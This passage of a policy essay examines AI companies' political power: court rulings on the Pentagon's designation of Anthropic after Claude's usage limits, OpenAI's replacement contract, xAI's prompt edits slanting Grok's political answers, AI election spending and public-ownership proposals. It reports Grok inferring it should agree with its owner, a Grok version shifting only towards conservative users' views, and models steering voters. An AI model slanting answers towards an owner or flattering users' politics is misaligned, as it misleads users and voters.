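That ruling went against Anthropic by two votes to one and rested mainly on the wording of the 2018 Act. The law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's motive did not matter. Its lack of access to the model after delivery did not matter either, because the restrictions would already be inside the model.

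MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a defence system that might "fail to engage". The evidence for this worry was fairly thin. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one federal agency, and Anthropic had objected that a military operation would break its terms.

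Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. In one case, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. A refusal by a different version of the model, since fixed, is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in battle, though the general worry is still reasonable because nobody can test how a model will respond to every order it might receive there.

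The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted, based on largely the same events. Their rulings do not formally contradict each other, because they concern different orders. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a security threat.

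Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from Trump's wider ban and from Hegseth's boycott, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to put those contractors at risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad significance to settle. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s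 Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's replacement agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth's post. People have described the agreement both as giving up the limits Anthropic wanted and as a stricter version of them. OpenAI's account, published the next day, gives some support to both descriptions.

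OpenAI named three uses it would not allow, one more than Anthropic had insisted on: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language it released also let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and it defined the prohibitions largely by existing rules. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, but the clause did not seem to prohibit anything where none of them required it. The Pentagon writes its own policy, though OpenAI maintained that the contract fixed the rules as they stood when it signed.

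Critics quickly noticed this, and within days OpenAI announced new wording on surveillance. Under it, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models to monitor Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the models without a further contract change. The new wording is much closer to Anthropic's position, although a ban on intentional surveillance may allow an agency to keep what it collects about Americans by accident.

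OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. If these controls work as OpenAI described, it should know more about how the military uses its models than Anthropic did. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. But OpenAI released only extracts from the contract, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether he was right.

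The September ruling may make those controls less secure. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, a filter that blocks the same task might count too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) suggests that the government could now use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. OpenAI seems an obvious candidate if the Pentagon ever objected to its filters.

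### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic never agreed to the two uses, and Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel it. The refusal also made public a negotiation that would normally have stayed private, so voters learned what the military was demanding from AI companies. The lawsuits later exposed officials' emails and the memo behind the designation. The public argument probably also helped lead to OpenAI's revised wording on surveillance.

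Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI for long. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to supply GenAI.mil. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from the Maven Smart System, military software made by Palantir. When several companies have similar models, one company's refusal mostly just delays the government until it switches suppliers, and each additional supplier makes it more likely that one will agree.

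While the Pentagon was still a customer, Anthropic had no way to check that it kept to the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, but added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's lines. If an official had secretly used Claude to watch the opposition, Anthropic would probably have found out from a whistleblower or a newspaper, if at all.

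Instead of relying on a promise it cannot check, a developer could try to train the limit into the model, which would then refuse even when nobody at the company was monitoring its use. But the D.C. Circuit's September ruling treated this kind of restriction as a supply chain risk, so a company that builds it in may be excluded.

The two limits also did not cover most partisan use. A ban on mass surveillance might stop a government from reading a whole population's messages, but it would not obviously stop officials from tracking a short list of opponents, as South Korea's defence minister tried to do with 14 people in 2024, or from searching the tax returns of one party's donors. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is relevant if a government wants to replace soldiers who might disobey, but that danger is further off.

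Fear of punishment may also discourage other companies from refusing a government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express concern about the government's measures, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in place. Anthropic kept growing after Judge Lin blocked most of them, but a smaller company might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

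*DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The best-known signatories, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democratic presidents, but others had served Republican ones. The group's prediction is difficult to test because a company that gives in quietly leaves no public dispute to count.

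### Should a supplier set terms for an elected government?

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also need to know in advance what their software will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but an officer under attack can't be expected to call a supplier for permission.

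Executives have political loyalties too. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024, so Trump's officials had some reason to ask whether his objections were really about safety. The record suggests that they were, or at least that they were not partisan. Anthropic had sold Claude to the same administration for about a year on the same two conditions, and it let the Pentagon use Claude for much other military work.

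The usual reply to Hegseth is that any supplier may decline a sale. Even people who support the designation accept this. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* but agrees that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product. Amodei was refusing to let Anthropic's product be part of some military decisions. It is hard to say that he was claiming a veto over those decisions, because he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

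The strength of this reply depends on whether the government can use another supplier. If only one company had a model good enough for a vital task, its refusal would come close to a veto, and Hegseth's objection would be much stronger. In February 2026 the Pentagon had at least three other suppliers. It could have ended the contract, as Lin pointed out, and it did not need a government-wide ban or a boycott to protect its authority over the army.

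The executive's own lawyers usually decide first what the law allows, often in secret, and a court may not review their answer for years. "Lawful" is therefore not the neutral standard that Hegseth's position assumes, and a promise to use AI only lawfully is least reassuring when the party in office wants to use it against its rivals. Congress could address much of this problem by legislating on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its rules would have the democratic authority that Amodei's lacked and would apply whichever company supplied the model.

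Without such a law, some of the few limits on what the military may do with AI come from private negotiations. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and the public had no say in which ones it kept.

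## What are the political risks of leaving AI to companies?

Private ownership keeps AI out of officials' direct control, but an owner can change how a popular system answers political questions. In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed the instructions behind its chatbot's political answers. A developer can also spend money to influence who regulates it. Two political networks funded largely by people in the AI industry spent more than $100 million on the 2026 elections. A company that can refuse a government might also help the governing party in return for contracts or lenient treatment, though such a trade is much harder to prove.

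### How xAI changed Grok's answers

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users on X, the social network Musk also owns. In June 2025 it told one of them that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Asked which side had been more violent since 2016, it now named the left.

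The New York Times tested these changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters recreated older versions of Grok by applying the system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's question. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third had shifted left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Changing the prompts was therefore a very easy but imprecise way for Musk to influence Grok's answers.

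Some changes to Grok closely followed Musk's opinions. When the chatbot listed misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes (WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). The most plainly partisan answer, in July, was that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and it cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Fortune, 2025).

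xAI and Musk gave several explanations for Grok's behaviour that year. A staff member had acted alone in May, the company said, in adding a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to the prompt. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact, while xAI blamed outdated code that had exposed Grok to extremist posts for 16 hours. A new version, Grok 4, then began searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. The Decoder (2025) relays xAI's explanation that the model had inferred it should agree with its maker. The company added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and published the change, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison (2025)).

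Outsiders could follow much of this because xAI was editing a prompt. They would have found it much harder to trace a change made in training, let alone a secret loyalty.

It is less clear that Musk was helping the governing party. He had fallen out with President Trump in June 2025 and announced on 5 July that he was founding his own party. His edits reflected his own politics, which overlapped with the Republicans' but weren't under their control.

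### Is a biased answer evidence of an owner's influence?

Later studies found that Grok still leaned right, but also that a model can lean heavily one way without any sign that its owner asked for it. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reported an experiment by the research studio Convovo, which told two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted this.

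Much of Grok's preference for Republicans seems to have come from web search results. When Convovo repeated 30 races with web search switched off, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. GPT still picked Democrats in 24. The researchers could not rule out instructions from xAI, because every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens of text that they could not see or remove.

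Convovo used the interface for software developers. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, though simple rewording avoided the refusals. Ordinary users probably see open advice much less often. After the election, researchers had 167 people ask their own ChatGPT accounts whom they should have voted for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match, usually a Democrat, in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election.

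Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, looked for a subtler kind of bias, in which a chatbot agrees with some users more than others. He ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. On abortion, Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, but the newer Grok 4.3 moved only towards those of conservatives. A test that averaged the answers given to all users could miss this difference. The pattern is worrying in a chatbot whose owner funds political campaigns, but the experiment can't show whether xAI intended it.

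The most direct test of favouritism, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026), found none. It compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, using a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's version seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats, mainly because Grokipedia exaggerated differences between politicians, making the most conservative sound further right and the most liberal further left.

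Koch and Posztos then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's America PAC had spent at least $100,000. On the study's scale, Grokipedia moved their biographies 0.172 to the right, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The difference could easily be due to chance. The result rules out a large favour to the Republicans in races where the PAC spent money, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight one.

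### Spending on the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a political network founded in August 2025, wants light federal regulation of AI that overrides stricter state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that its Public First Action committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

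The fullest totals come from shortly after the November vote, so later filings may change them slightly. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at at least $54 million. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

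Both networks supported candidates from both parties, mostly to get the policies they wanted. Leading the Future has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats. It pledged $2 million to Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, where its candidates all had Trump's support (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*), and spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican who lost in South Carolina. It also spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat. Public First's candidates included the Democrat Valerie Foushee and the Republican Celeste Maloy, though it had more success with Democrats (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

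This can still mean that companies choose their own regulators. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The group spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Anthropic's side spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The side that spent more lost, so it is hard to attribute the result to money alone. But a legislator considering a similar law might still notice that it can attract an $8 million campaign against them.

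The AI industry became less willing to spend on elections once it was clear how unpopular AI was. Its two biggest political networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the winners the industry backed also disappointed it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

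Money can do more to stop a law than to pass one, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and opponents of regulation need only 41 sympathetic senators to block one. Companies have also lobbied the executive branch to shorten the government's early access to new models.

Musk, who owns a major AI developer, was also one of the largest political donors in the country. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. His spending was also more partisan, as his America PAC has mainly backed Republicans. Not all of this should be counted as AI money, because he also has rocket, satellite and car businesses.

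### Help in return for contracts or leniency

A trade of favours is hard to prove because a donation and a government contract can each be legal and have an innocent explanation. For example, political spending by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, doesn't establish that the company's deal to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon was part of a bargain. He was paying for a network that later supported several of Trump's chosen candidates, which might make the deal look suspicious, but the money was his own, the network backed Democrats too, and the Pentagon had also turned to Google and xAI.

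Paying a president doesn't reliably buy leniency. In January 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts, with most of the money going towards his presidential library. The Federal Trade Commission still took Meta to trial that April to try to break it up. A message offering help, or a decision that treated one company differently from its competitors for no good reason, would be better evidence of a trade of favours than a payment.

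AI developers could also offer a party help that is harder to trace than money. Political committees have to report what they spend on adverts, but xAI would not have to report a change that made Grok's answers slightly more favourable to the governing party. A developer could also tell officials what the party's opponents ask its chatbot.

### Can a state be too weak?

Preventing these abuses requires a state strong enough to restrain large companies, but a state that strong can also be dangerous. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) analyses this problem using the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only while the state and society roughly balance each other. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan"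 that cannot keep order or protect rights. Both the state and society keep trying to gain power, and new technology can upset the balance.

AI could do so in either direction. It might make monitoring so cheap that a government could punish every minor offence. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often ignore this when people do it, but it led to a recall of the software in 2022. AI could also help private groups hide money and identities from the state, or organise faster than state agencies can respond.

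The argument is mostly conceptual, and it does not fit AI companies well because the "society" in the corridor is mainly citizens and the groups they form. If a developer gained power at the state's expense, citizens might gain none of it and could end up with a government too weak to protect them and a company they cannot vote out.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI developers before they decide they need to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. His plan would ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. This works only while dangerous models need a lot of chips to train. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Once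 a model exists, a handful of chips may be enough to run it, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

Barnett lists company influence as one of 15 obstacles and rates it as reversible. But he considers algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, companies that delay a law by a few years might cause lasting effects, even if they don't control politics permanently.

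Barnett is concerned with catastrophe rather than elections, and his argument is weaker when applied to partisan abuses. A government could make xAI disclose its political instructions with a valid law and a court able to fine the company, without controlling every chip. The American state also seemed able to act when a single letter led Anthropic to take two models offline. Barnett's remedies, which include chip tracking and possibly resident inspectors, guard against a state too weak to control developers, but they would give the executive still more power over them, at some risk of despotism.

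### Are companies less accountable than governments?

Companies can't arrest their critics, tax them or search their homes. This limits the harm a company can do by itself, but only as long as the state doesn't give companies such powers. Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that the East India Company collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown took over.

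Companies, unlike governments, do not face elections. Stanger argues that people who depend on AI companies have "no exit and no voice". She is right that they have little voice. In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided to withhold its most capable model from the public and offer it to about 50 partners. This may have been wise, but nobody else could vote on it. Her claim about exit seems overstated, because people who dislike Grok's politics can switch to another chatbot, an option they don't have with a government body such as a tax agency.

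Elections are also a weaker check on a government that is using AI to win them. Voters can elect a government that will stop a company from misusing AI, but a governing party that misuses AI may damage voters' ability to remove it. So the worst abuses by a state seem more dangerous than the worst abuses by a company acting alone, even though voters choose the government and not the company.

Defenders of private control reply that competition, shareholders, employees and the law restrain companies. Competition does give users a choice, and it seems to have affected xAI, which sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, whose answers were about as neutral as ChatGPT's. But some people want a chatbot that agrees with them, and companies may gain customers by providing one. Switching is also harder because users generally cannot take their history with a chatbot to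 a competitor.

Shareholders are probably a weak restraint on political bias. Most want profits, so they are likely to object only if the bias loses the company customers, and they may welcome spending that keeps regulation away. Some can't remove the person in charge, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta created an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about content and put more than $200 million into it. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board.

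Employees have done more. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff strongly objected, although he had already given the first. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so executives have reason to listen to them. That influence would shrink if AI took over their work. Employees also can't object to changes they don't know about, and it takes only a few people to edit a prompt.

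The law is potentially the strongest restraint, but US law protects much of this conduct. Companies may spend unlimited sums on independent political campaigns, and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run adverts on political issues without naming its donors. The First Amendment, which helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, would probably also protect xAI if Congress ordered Grok to be neutral. Laws against bribery and selling favours do apply, but if a company were helping the governing party, the federal prosecutors responsible for enforcing them would answer to that party's president.

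## What forms could public ownership of AI take?

Public ownership of AI can mean anything from a state taking over a developer to a state lending computers to university researchers. A governing party's power over the AI depends more on who appoints the managers, who votes the shares and who can change the model's instructions than on the size of the state's share.

Two proposals dominated the American debate in 2026. A Senate bill would take half the stock of every large AI company, and OpenAI discussed giving the government about 5% of its own. By early December, neither had led to a law or a deal.

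| Form | Who appoints the managers | Who votes the state's shares | Who can direct the model | What a governing party could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Usually the executive | The executive | Officials, through the managers | Slant the model and keep the newest version to itself |
| Half stake with votes | A board that may be evenly split | A public commission | The chief executive, unless a majority of the board objects | Block major decisions, or take control with one ally |
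| Small non-voting stake | The existing board | Nobody | The company | Trade contracts and lenient rules for favours |
| Public option | The agency or university that runs it | There are no shares | The operator | Slant the answers or read users' questions |
| Public computing | The facility's operator | There are no shares | Whoever trains a model there | Choose who gets computing time |

### Full nationalization

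If the United States nationalized an AI developer, the president would probably appoint its managers, unless Congress wrote a charter that gave someone else that power. An official who wanted a chatbot to favour the governing party would no longer have to persuade or threaten a company. Musk changed Grok's political answers by having xAI edit a short prompt, and a manager loyal to the president could do the same. The governing party would also get new models before anyone outside the government.

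Nationalization still has some advantages. It would end political spending by the developer's owners and let the state halt a dangerous project without first winning a court case against the company.

It would also be very expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At that price, and with Anthropic at about $900 billion, a bare majority of both companies would cost about $1.15 trillion. President Trump ruled out nationalizing frontier labs in an interview with TIME magazine but did not rule out smaller stakes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*.

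### The case for owning half

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont makes the best-known case for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argues that developers trained their models on everyone's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying, so everyone should share in the proceeds. He also argues that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of a technology that will affect everyone's life. With voting shares, the public could block decisions that hurt people.

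The argument about training data supports a payment, but a government could collect that through an ordinary tax. The argument about control is more relevant to political abuse. A shareholder with enough votes could insist that Grok be neutral, something Congress probably could not do. But a governing party could use the same votes to insist on a slant, without passing a law that voters and courts could see.

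Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June 2026. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, chips and other AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". The bill defines "AI services" as developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would therefore apply to chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them.

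Each company would pay a one-time tax in new shares. If it has N shares already and the government is to hold a fraction s of the new total, the company must issue

N × s / (1 − s)

new shares. For a half stake, that equals N. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over. An investor who owned 20 of the original shares would go from 20% of the company to 10%. The company would owe more stock whenever it issued new shares to anyone else, so the government's half would not shrink.

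The tax takes half of every class of share, including the special classes that control of an AI company often depends on. Anthropic, for instance, has a class that lets an outside trust elect most of its board. The government's fund would hold as many of those shares as the trust.

### What half the votes can do

With exactly half the votes, the fund can block any motion from private shareholders, and it can pass its own if at least one of them votes with it. For example, if the fund has 100 votes and private shareholders have the other 100, a motion from the fund that they all oppose is tied and fails. If one private shareholder with a single vote changes sides, the fund wins by 101 to 99.

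The fund might not even need an ally, because many small investors in listed companies never vote. If the holders of 15 private shares didn't vote, the fund would win by 100 to 85. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to list their shares, which would make this outcome much more likely.

Sanders expected the fund to have equal representation on each company's board, but the bill requires its managers to elect as many directors as the fund's shares allow, which could be more than half. American companies usually give each seat to whoever gets the most votes, so a side with slightly more votes can win every seat.

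A founder would also have a strong reason to make a deal with a governing party that influenced the fund. Someone with 60% of the votes before the tax would have 30% after it, with 20% left for other private investors. The founder could no longer win a contested vote without the fund, while the fund could win with support from any other shareholder. The party might offer to keep the founder in charge in return for political help, and the remaining shareholders could not stop them.

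When the fund's directors and the private directors are tied, things stay as they are. This protects the public fairly well against a merger or a change to the company's charter, since neither can usually go ahead without a vote. It protects much less well against system prompt edits like xAI's in 2025, because chief executives don't put those to a vote. If the fund's directors asked an evenly divided board to reverse an edit and every private director refused, the edit would stay.

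The bill's penalty for underpaying the tax could remove the tie, because it appears to raise the government's holding to at least 60%, which would require issuing 150 new shares for every 100 old ones. The Treasury, under a secretary the president appoints, would write the rules on what each company owes. A company could challenge the bill in court, but it would risk its independence if it lost.

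### Who would choose the commissioners?

A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint four commissioners, including the chair, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

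Sanders's Senate office referred to "bipartisan names provided by Congress" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill does not require the lists to be bipartisan. The minority leaders submit no names. For five of the seats, the majority leader or the Speaker must consult the senior minority member of a committee, but need not take the advice. If one party held the White House and both chambers, it could appoint four of its own members, enough for a majority, and fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

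The lists would be a much better safeguard under divided government. From January 2027, for example, Trump would have to choose from names supplied by Democratic leaders. But he might refuse to nominate anyone, since the bill sets a 30-day deadline but no penalty for missing it.

Commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill does not stagger. A party that controlled the presidency and Congress in early 2029 could fill all seven seats at once, and its majority would last until 2034, a year after the next president took office. That overlap could protect the commission from a hostile new president, but it could also let a defeated party keep its hold on the companies. The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, though the courts might not uphold that limit.

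The bill has some stronger safeguards. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years after leaving. The fund would pay the commission's costs, so a hostile Congress could not simply withhold its annual budget. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

The commission and its directors would pursue five goals, which don't include political neutrality: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission could justify a demand for friendlier answers about the government as a matter of public safety, and the bill protects directors from lawsuits for advancing the goals even when that harms the company. The commission's annual report on what the directors did would leave out confidential company information, so voters might never learn of a conversation about a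 model's political instructions.

Congress could fix several of these faults without changing the size of the stake. It could give the minority leaders control of some of the lists, stagger the terms, and forbid the commission to influence the AI's answers on political topics. As written, the bill relies heavily on the party in power to choose people who will not do it favours.

### The dividend

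Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at mid-2026 valuations, and that an annual payout of 5% could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion,

or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people.

The bill only authorises Congress to appropriate the money, so the payment is not automatic. The source of the cash is also unclear, because the fund would hold shares and no payout may require it to sell them. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay their shareholders $700 billion a year in total for it to receive $350 billion. If they paid less, the commission might press them for higher profits, perhaps at the expense of safety.

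A dividend might also help whichever party was in power when it was paid. Alaska, which Sanders cites as a model, pays residents from its oil fund. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, when the governor was up for re-election, and $1,312 a year later. Oil prices were unusually high in 2022, so the fall doesn't prove electioneering, but elected officials set the amount. Under the Sanders bill, a party could propose a large payment shortly before an election.

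None of this is likely to happen soon. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November, but unfinished bills lapse in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and Trump could veto the new version. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law's constitutionality.

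### OpenAI's 5% and Trump's deals

OpenAI's idea would cost the company much less. In July 2026, news outlets reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. He also suggested that other leading developers give similar amounts to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters at the time that Anthropic had held no such talks.

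A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion, or about $205 per American, at the valuation the company was seeking in the autumn. Paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each person about $10. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave up 5% instead of half, the annual payment would be around $100.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the offer as a "political move" to win favour with the administration. It might be that, but it could also be a cheap way to head off legislation like the Sanders bill. According to the article, a deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress.

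Nobody has published terms, so it is unclear whether the shares would carry votes. Trump has pointed to Intel as a model. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker for about 9.9% of its stock. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which on paper leaves Intel's managers free to run the company.

A non-voting stake would not make a developer safe from political pressure, because a president can evidently influence who runs a company without any shareholder votes. Days before the government's stake in Intel was announced, Trump had called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Trump told Fortune (2026) that he had asked Tan to give the country 10% "for free" and that Tan agreed at once. In November 2026 the White House helped Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia less than two weeks after the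 board had removed him, although the government owned no Nvidia shares.

A tiny stake can also carry great power if its terms allow. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some company decisions, and the company's charter names Trump personally as the one who must consent to them while he is president. A similar share in an AI developer might let one politician block the company from appointing an independent safety team or ending a government contract.

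By late 2026 the administration had made or announced dozens of such investments. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals worth about $30 billion. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* tracks 41 companies. Fifteen of those deals had closed, four had partly closed and 22 had only been announced.

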